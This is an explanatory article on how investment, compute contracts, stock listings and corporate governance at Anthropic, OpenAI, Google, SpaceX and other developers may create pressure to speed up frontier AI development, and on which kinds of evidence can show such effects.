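# Commercial incentives and competitive pressure in frontier AI development

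## The companies, the money and the kinds of evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026 these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with several Chinese companies close behind. All of them need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. They often have to reserve it years before they know how much customers will buy. The investors who pay for this compute and the suppliers who build it therefore have a stake in how soon the next model arrives. So do employees who own shares, governments that buy the models, and rival developers.

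Speed matters because testing a model and building safeguards for it take time. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). People in and around the industry disagree about how much commercial pressure shortens safety work, partly because the money is much easier to document than its influence.

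### How each company earns money

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. In November 2026 Mint put its audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom almost 100 million pay $8 a month or more. OpenAI makes money from the rest through advertising, which it launched in February. It also sells Codex, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software with little supervision). OpenAI doubled its sales to businesses in the third quarter of 2026, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic.

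Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses, which pay according to how much they use. It has ruled out advertising. Its growth came from its own coding agent, Claude Code. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Mint reported that much of the spending within the biggest customers comes from a small number of heavy users, nearly all software engineers, and that many such users have begun to switch to cheaper models. A developer whose product falls behind can quickly lose a good deal of income.

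Google builds the Gemini models. It earns most of its money from search advertising and can use those profits to pay for AI. It also sells Gemini through subscriptions and its cloud business. Google competes with Anthropic, but also supplies it with compute and owns part of it. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November, Google and Amazon each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also depends on advertising. Its Muse assistant competes with ChatGPT for consumers, and can arrange a dinner or find tickets for a sold-out concert.

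Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in 2023. It is now part of his rocket and satellite company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI, and it rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or roughly $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. Many publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. They charge for hosted access or cloud computing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, or training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. If distillation works well, it shortens how long a leading developer can charge premium prices.

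### From a non-profit to the stock market

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk, pledged $1 billion towards AI that would benefit humanity rather than shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than a non-profit could raise. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, OpenAI then created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. That arm has since become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A group of OpenAI staff led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

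OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had language models but had kept them from the general public. Within ten weeks it announced a rival chatbot, Bard. It merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and launched Gemini that December. When Gemini 3 became popular with users in late 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* described internal memos in which OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents and moved people onto improving ChatGPT. The ads appeared about two months later.

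Coding agents changed the order again. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, OpenAI expects $35 billion, while Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects Anthropic to take in $53 billion. The bank has reason to be optimistic because it is selling the shares. The two companies also count sales through cloud partners such as Amazon differently. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and OpenAI records $80. Anthropic is probably ahead, but by less than the $18 billion gap between the two forecasts.

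SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed on the stock market in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion with the extra shares its banks were entitled to sell. Anthropic followed on 19 November, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. This raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17. At the close, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those promised to staff, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

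OpenAI is still private. It filed its own listing papers in June but now aims to list in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the Financial Times, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at around $13.5 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million. OpenAI has a more urgent need than Anthropic to keep investors persuaded.

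### Terms for money and for speed

Developers and journalists often give revenue as a run rate, or annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period, such as the latest month, to a full year. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) warns that this differs from the revenue a company books over a year. The gap is wide for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, yet the company booked only $4.59 billion during 2025. Both figures can be right, because a $9 billion run rate corresponds to about $750 million in one month, and the company brought in far less in the earlier months of the year. A company can also choose which period to scale up, so one unusually good month can inflate the figure.

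The remaining terms come from economics and help explain why companies might move too fast. An externality is a cost that one party's action imposes on others and that the party therefore ignores when deciding. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in lost profit and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, of which $0.5 billion would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would produce a net gain of $4 billion for society as a whole but leave the developer $0.5 billion worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances will release the model without the extra testing.

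The prize is the extra profit or power that a developer expects from arriving first. It is smaller than the market, because a company that came second would still earn something. Revenue projections therefore don't measure it. Goldman Sachs projects revenue of $636 billion for Anthropic in 2030, William Blair, a bank with no part in the share sale, projects $414 billion, and OpenAI has told investors that it is aiming for $446 billion. The prize depends on the gap between first and second place. If the winner makes 100, the prize is 10 when the runner-up makes 90 and 80 when the runner-up makes 20. The record so far is mixed on which case is more realistic. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue within about a year, which suggests that the benefit of being ahead is temporary. Executives who expect AI systems to start building better AI systems tend to think that a lead gained at that point could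 last.

Racing means developing faster than the developers would jointly choose, because each fears losing to a rival. A company with no competitor might also hurry to serve paying customers, but that would not be racing. Pacing means deliberately holding capability development to a speed at which safety work can keep up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace itself. The following month, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the company's prospectus that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. On that reading, Anthropic fits this definition of racing, since it would prefer a slower pace for everyone but will not adopt one alone.

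### What the different sources can establish

Audited filings are the strongest evidence about commercial ties, judged by who has checked the evidence and what happens to a person who gets it wrong. An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. An outside auditor has examined the annual accounts in it (the quarterly figures usually get a lighter check), and shareholders can sue over material misstatements. For instance, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) establishes that a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Filings can also reveal a partner's business. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted in June that the public first learned of Anthropic's compute contract with xAI from SpaceX's filing.

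Even a filing leaves room for interpretation. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the compute contracts with named suppliers that Anthropic disclosed in October at roughly $637 billion. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion for compute, chips and data centres, including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers. The risks listed in a prospectus are also poor evidence about motive. Lawyers include every danger they can think of, because a company that has warned its shareholders is harder to sue. Anthropic's warning to investors that rivals may overtake it does not prove that fear of rivals moved a release date.

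Court exhibits are weaker evidence of totals but much better evidence of motive, because they include messages that people wrote without expecting the public to read them. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit made public a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that, if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A court has since dismissed the suit, but the email still shows that the founders were thinking about rivalry with Google before OpenAI existed. However, each side selects messages that help its case, and a striking line from 2015 may not explain much about a decision in 2026.

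Governments publish contract awards, lobbying reports and the financial interests of senior officials. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of AI tools for national security. Such a disclosure reliably identifies the parties, the purpose and the maximum spending. It does not show how much the department later spent or whether the work changed OpenAI's plans. Officials' financial forms are also limited, because they give the value of holdings only in broad bands.

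Company statements rank lower because the company chooses what to include. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The announcement is good evidence of the submission, but it included neither a price nor a number of shares. Statements about performance need more care. OpenAI answered doubts about its fundraising in December by citing 70% growth in annualised revenue over the third quarter, a figure that outsiders cannot check while the company publishes no accounts.

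Reports from unnamed sources come last, though they are often the only evidence available on a private company. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment. Such a report shows that someone with apparent access made the claim, perhaps someone who wanted investors to hear it. Some of these reports have proved accurate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* notes that Anthropic's S-1 confirmed a series of earlier Reuters exclusives. Press reports in the spring had put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion; subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total in the S-1 gives about $4.7 billion. Reports about plans have been less reliable, if only because plans change, as with several outlets' reports that OpenAI would list as early as September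 2026.

### A documented tie is not a demonstrated effect on pace

A tie is documented when a reliable record shows that money, shares, a contract or a job connects two parties. A tie affects pace if it leads a developer to train or release a model sooner or later than it otherwise would have. Showing such an effect requires further evidence, such as a decision-maker's own account of the reasons at the time, or a schedule change that other explanations don't account for.

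Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows how easily the two claims are confused. The Straits Times wrote that the company released the model "seeking to keep pace" with OpenAI, which had just launched GPT-6 Astra. Both release dates are public, but the motive is the reporter's inference, and Anthropic might have had the model ready that month regardless. The "code red" memos are better evidence because they record managers moving staff in response to a named rival. However, they concern which products OpenAI worked on and don't show whether anyone cut short a safety test.

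Expectations about the technology can also affect financial decisions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*, citing The Information, reports that Altman wrote to staff in June 2026 that the faster AI seemed likely to start improving itself, the more OpenAI might benefit from delaying its listing. Someone who saw only that OpenAI's research sped up while its listing slipped might easily, and wrongly, conclude that the delay had sped up the research. Large financial commitments also don't determine whether a company speeds up or slows down. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts and a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

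## How investment and computing contracts create pressure for speed

People who believe that money speeds up AI development usually picture a loop. Investors give a developer money, and the developer uses it to reserve compute years in advance. Those contracts commit it to large bills, which it can pay only if revenue keeps growing fast. Customers will pay only for a model about as good as the best available. A leading model attracts more investors, and the developer reserves more compute. Outsiders could check most of these steps for the first time when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

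### Anthropic's revenue, losses and cash

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of that loss was an accounting charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares) and similar instruments. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion with the right to swap the loan for shares now worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, Anthropic owes the investor something worth $3 billion and must record a $2 billion loss, even though it has spent no cash. The charge grows as investors become more optimistic. It was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. The operating loss for the first half of 2026, which excludes this charge, was only $693 million.

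Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million between April and June, then lost $567 million between July and September. The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

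At the end of June Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* points out that the cash alone equalled 80% of all the money the company had raised since its founding. Investors' money has therefore paid for less compute than the loop suggests. Anthropic needed that money in 2025, when compute cost $7.3 billion and revenue was $4.6 billion, but in the first half of 2026 customers paid it nearly twice its compute bill of $8.95 billion. Its reserves probably matter more now as reassurance for suppliers, because a company that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer can still pay in ten years.

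### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank in the October filing, and published estimates differed widely. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters took its figure of $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, while MarketWatch and the New York Times reached $807 billion by including conditional deals. On 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Agreements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

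Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the terms of the main contracts. The table uses the higher Google figure from the November amendment. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
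| Google | About $121.3bn | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only after missed targets or a serious breach |
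| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot lease its site in time |

These seven contracts come to about $644 billion. The official total must therefore include about $250 billion in other agreements, or more if it includes only the firm part of the SpaceXAI deal.

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It is committed to much less than the headline figure of its SpaceXAI contract, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the contract would cost $37.2 billion a year, or about 55% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue ($16.96 billion times four, or $67.8 billion). If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards.

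The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments roughly equal Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Payments then average about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030, so revenue has to grow by roughly 70% to cover compute alone.

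That target is modest for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter. Either of the 2030 forecasts, $414 billion or $636 billion, would cover the bills several times over. The danger is in ordering computing capacity for growth that doesn't happen. In a podcast early in 2026, Amodei said that a developer that planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got only fivefold would go bankrupt. Anthropic's disclosed contracts seem more cautious than that, although the company is likely to sign more.

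### When a fixed bill makes a company hurry

Compute contracts should create the most pressure for speed at developers with heavy losses and little cash. If a developer might run out of money, or investors might refuse to pay for its next round of compute, a month of lost profit could threaten the company itself. Without that risk, a larger compute bill doesn't make an early release more profitable. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a month in profit. Delaying it by a month costs $2 billion whether the developer owes its suppliers $1 billion that month or $6 billion, because it has to pay them either way.

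Contracts might also encourage speed by delivering chips on a fixed date, since a developer with a new data centre will want to use it. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. But postponing a training run need not leave the chips idle. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and reports that customers want more than it can supply. It could use the spare chips to serve customers and rent less of the short-notice compute that cost it $5 billion in the third quarter. Postponing a training run during a shortage could therefore save money for a while.

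### Why revenue depends on the newest model

Anthropic's existing models are very profitable. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and, on Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Its operating loss therefore came mainly from work on future models. If Anthropic could count on its customers to stay, it could stop training new models and make a great deal of money.

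The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors, in a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This is strong evidence that revenue depends on frequent releases, because the company is describing its own business. It doesn't show how long the gap between releases can be before customers start to leave.

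Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to model quality, saying that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. But Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of a slowdown that also covers July and August. Price cuts and discounts explain little either, since growth would have been about 52% without the roughly $600 million they took off revenue. A shortage of compute may also have held sales back, and no company can grow by 144% a quarter for long. The slowdown fits the idea that customers punish a developer for falling behind, but it would probably have happened to some extent anyway.

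Investors also fund companies they expect to lead. When Anthropic (2026) announced its funding round in May, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested, said the company's momentum positioned it to lead the next phase of AI. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

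Anthropic acknowledged in the draft prospectus that safety research needs the same chips, money and researchers as the next model. It has said that in a sample week in July, 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety. A developer under pressure to train its next model sooner could be tempted to reduce that share, although one week's figure isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has done so.

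### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times as large, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Part of the revenue gap exists because Anthropic counts the cut that cloud partners keep as revenue and OpenAI doesn't. This matters because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the fees it paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that increase would lower its first-half revenue by about 17%. The same percentage cut would lower its third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

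OpenAI's compute plans are harder to determine because it publishes no accounts. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported the following February that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Even the lower figure is well above the $447.5 billion Anthropic has contracted to pay over the next four years, and OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic to pay it with.

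OpenAI therefore depends more on new investors. If its operating loss stayed at about $13.5 billion a quarter, the $20 billion it is trying to raise would cover only four and a half months of losses. That overstates the urgency somewhat, since OpenAI has other funds and operating losses usually include some non-cash costs such as pay in shares. Pejic argues that OpenAI is also caught in a "down-round trap", because stock-market investors might value it below the $1.25 trillion it is seeking privately, and a lower valuation would bring in less cash and make the company look like a loser. If financial commitments are pushing any leading developer to release models early, it is more likely to be OpenAI than Anthropic.

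### Money that goes round in a circle

Critics call some of these arrangements circular financing. Amazon invests cash in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon reports the payment as cloud revenue. If the deal helps Anthropic grow, Amazon's stake also gains value. By October Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. It can expect to receive at least $110 billion for compute by 2036. Google had invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets.

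Making an investment conditional on milestones links money to results more directly than an ordinary purchase of shares does. In April, Google made $30 billion of its investment in Anthropic conditional on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). By October, $20 billion remained to be paid, which suggests that Anthropic had met some of them. How much this rewards speed depends on the milestones. A revenue milestone with a deadline would give Anthropic a reason to release a model early, whereas a milestone for data-centre capacity might not.

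Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, also invests in its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Two months earlier, Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The plan was a nonbinding letter of intent, but under it each batch of chips would have released money that OpenAI could use to pay for more.

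Broadcom helps Anthropic borrow indirectly. A company that exists only for this purpose takes out loans, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its S-1. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, all of which sell it compute or chips.

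Circular financing is most worrying when no money comes from outside the circle. Anthropic's customers now pay it much more than it spends on compute, so its suppliers aren't simply funding their own sales. The arrangements still let a developer get compute sooner than its customers' payments would allow. They also give Amazon and Google reason to want Anthropic to grow, because they could lose money on both their shares and their contracts if it fell behind. This isn't evidence that either company has asked Anthropic to release a model sooner.

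In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of earlier versions of these deals. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, rights to some revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, leave other developers short of compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law or study whether the partnerships made anyone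 release models faster.

Anthropic has since given investors similar warnings. It notes that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

### Does owning part of a rival soften competition?

Google held about 14% of Anthropic before the listing, and its contract capped the stake at 15%. In theory, this weakens Google's incentive to compete with Anthropic. If Google wins a customer from Anthropic and makes $100 in profit that Anthropic would otherwise have made, Google's share of Anthropic's profits falls by about $14.

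The same reasoning applies to a race for the lead. In the earlier example, the winner makes 100 and the runner-up 20, so the prize for winning is 80. With a 14% stake in Anthropic, Google makes 102.8 if it wins (100 plus 14% of 20) and 34 if it loses (20 plus 14% of 100). Its prize shrinks by exactly 14%, to 68.8. Anthropic owns none of Google, so its prize is still 80 and it has as much reason to hurry as before.

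In a 2000 article on partial ownership, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop distinguished a right to share in a rival's profits from control over what the rival does. The example above involves only a share in the profits. With control, Google could also tell Anthropic to compete less. Google seems unlikely to have that control, because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters and the company has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. But Google's cash and chips help Anthropic train models faster. The softening of competition applies to one company and is modest, whereas the extra compute could be large, so Google's investment may well have sped up the race overall.

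SpaceX's position is different because it supplies a rival with chips that it could use itself. According to a passage from SpaceX's S-1 quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its next model, Grok 5, at one of its Colossus data centres while renting capacity there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The rent has since grown to $3.1 billion. The deal may slow SpaceX's work on Grok while speeding up Anthropic's development. SpaceX could also withdraw a large amount of compute at three months' notice, which gives Anthropic a reason to sign longer contracts elsewhere, even though those are harder to leave if it later wants to slow down.

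### The share price and fears of a bubble

Before the listing, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after seeing details of its finances. The shares gained 17% on their first day, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Within a week they had fallen below the $83 offer price to $73.85, more than a third below their first-day peak, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By 4 December they had climbed to $126, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion (*Anthropic Aktie*, 2026).

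The banks that sold Anthropic's shares seem to have found enough buyers. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* cites CNBC's figure of $93.5 billion raised, up from the $81.3 billion first announced. The increase is 15%, the usual size of the extra allotment that banks may buy in a share sale, so they probably bought all of it. Analysts at the bank Baird, who set a price target of $125, expect 2027 to be a strong year for AI spending.

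People who fear a bubble worry most about debt. Anthropic warned in November that some of its suppliers might fail to raise the money for the chips they had promised. Investors seem to treat the companies around OpenAI as a group. When the Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, shares in Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell. Anthropic's shares rose to a record, presumably because investors expected it to gain what OpenAI lost.

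An investment bubble could speed up AI development or slow it down. While money is plentiful, developers can reserve more compute than they could otherwise afford. A developer that expects funding to become scarce soon has a reason to impress investors quickly. After a crash, lenders would finance fewer data centres, and training would slow down regardless of what developers wanted.

### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

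At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. The share sale and the private placement in November raised at least another $107 billion, though a small part of that went to selling shareholders. Anthropic therefore has around $250 billion available. Without any revenue, that would pay for about two and a half years of contracted compute but leave nothing for staff and other costs.

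A short delay would cost far less. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a six-week delay only postponed that growth by six weeks, the company would take in about $2.5 billion less each quarter until it caught up, which it could afford for years. This assumes that customers wait. If a rival released a better model in those six weeks and the customers who switched never came back, Anthropic could lose much more. So its bills give Anthropic little reason to rush over the next year or two, and the fear of losing customers to a rival is a stronger reason.

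On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the company's shares rose by 15.9% that day. This is only a rough test of whether shareholders punish delay, because two other things could explain the rise. The index company MSCI had just added Anthropic to its main world indexes, which leads index funds to buy the shares, and an analyst had predicted strong growth. The delay may have had no effect on the share price, or may even have limited the rise, but it did not prevent it.

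## Who controls the companies, and what shareholders can demand

Anthropic's shareholders had no vote on the six-week delay. In an American company, the board oversees the business and hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for breaking their legal duties. Frontier developers have altered this arrangement, some to protect a public mission and some to keep founders in charge. The changes affect whether investors can force an earlier model release, and whether anyone can stop a chief executive who is moving too fast.

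### What directors owe shareholders

Most large American companies register in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, a court will not ask whether a decision was wise if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. If a board delayed a model because an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, a shareholder who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose.

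Directors have less freedom in the reasons they give. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling shareholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist defended measures against eBay, a minority shareholder, as protecting the site's culture of public service. The court struck down some of the measures and held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly set aside shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing costs the developer $1 billion and saves it only $0.5 billion, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A board that wrote down those figures and delayed purely for the public's sake would be in legal trouble. In practice nobody knows the figures, so the board could say it expected to save more than $1 billion, and a court would probably accept that.

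Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't need that argument, because Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A PBC board could openly choose the extra month of testing, but it could also choose to release, because the law requires only that the decision be informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that a sensible person could approve.

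Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's early-December price of $126, about 16,000 shares would be enough. A customer or member of the public with no shares cannot bring such a case, even if the company's model badly harmed them. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

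### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit also controlled the capped-profit arm created in 2019. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept a board seat.

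Investors and staff got Altman reinstated without a vote. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* adds that venture capitalists also pressed for his return and that the employees held valuable shares. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it risked losing nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

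Accounts differ on whether the dispute was about safety. Fortune describes safety concerns as reportedly part of the reason the board removed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board, and according to OpenAI's published summary of the findings, the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The crisis is strong evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that they would do so if the board announced a specific danger, because the directors gave the staff almost no explanation.

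Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, objects to such boards for a different reason. He compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept its independent board after Unilever bought the company. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune that the directors could do as they liked, however much it harmed Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. OpenAI's directors also had formal protection from removal, yet most of them lost their seats in under a week. Microsoft could plausibly have hired away OpenAI's whole staff and started again, which Unilever could hardly have done with Ben & Jerry's.

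### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. It also received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

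The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI's rule for directors is now stricter on paper than Anthropic's, since in the testing example OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the lost $1 billion, while Anthropic's could consider it.

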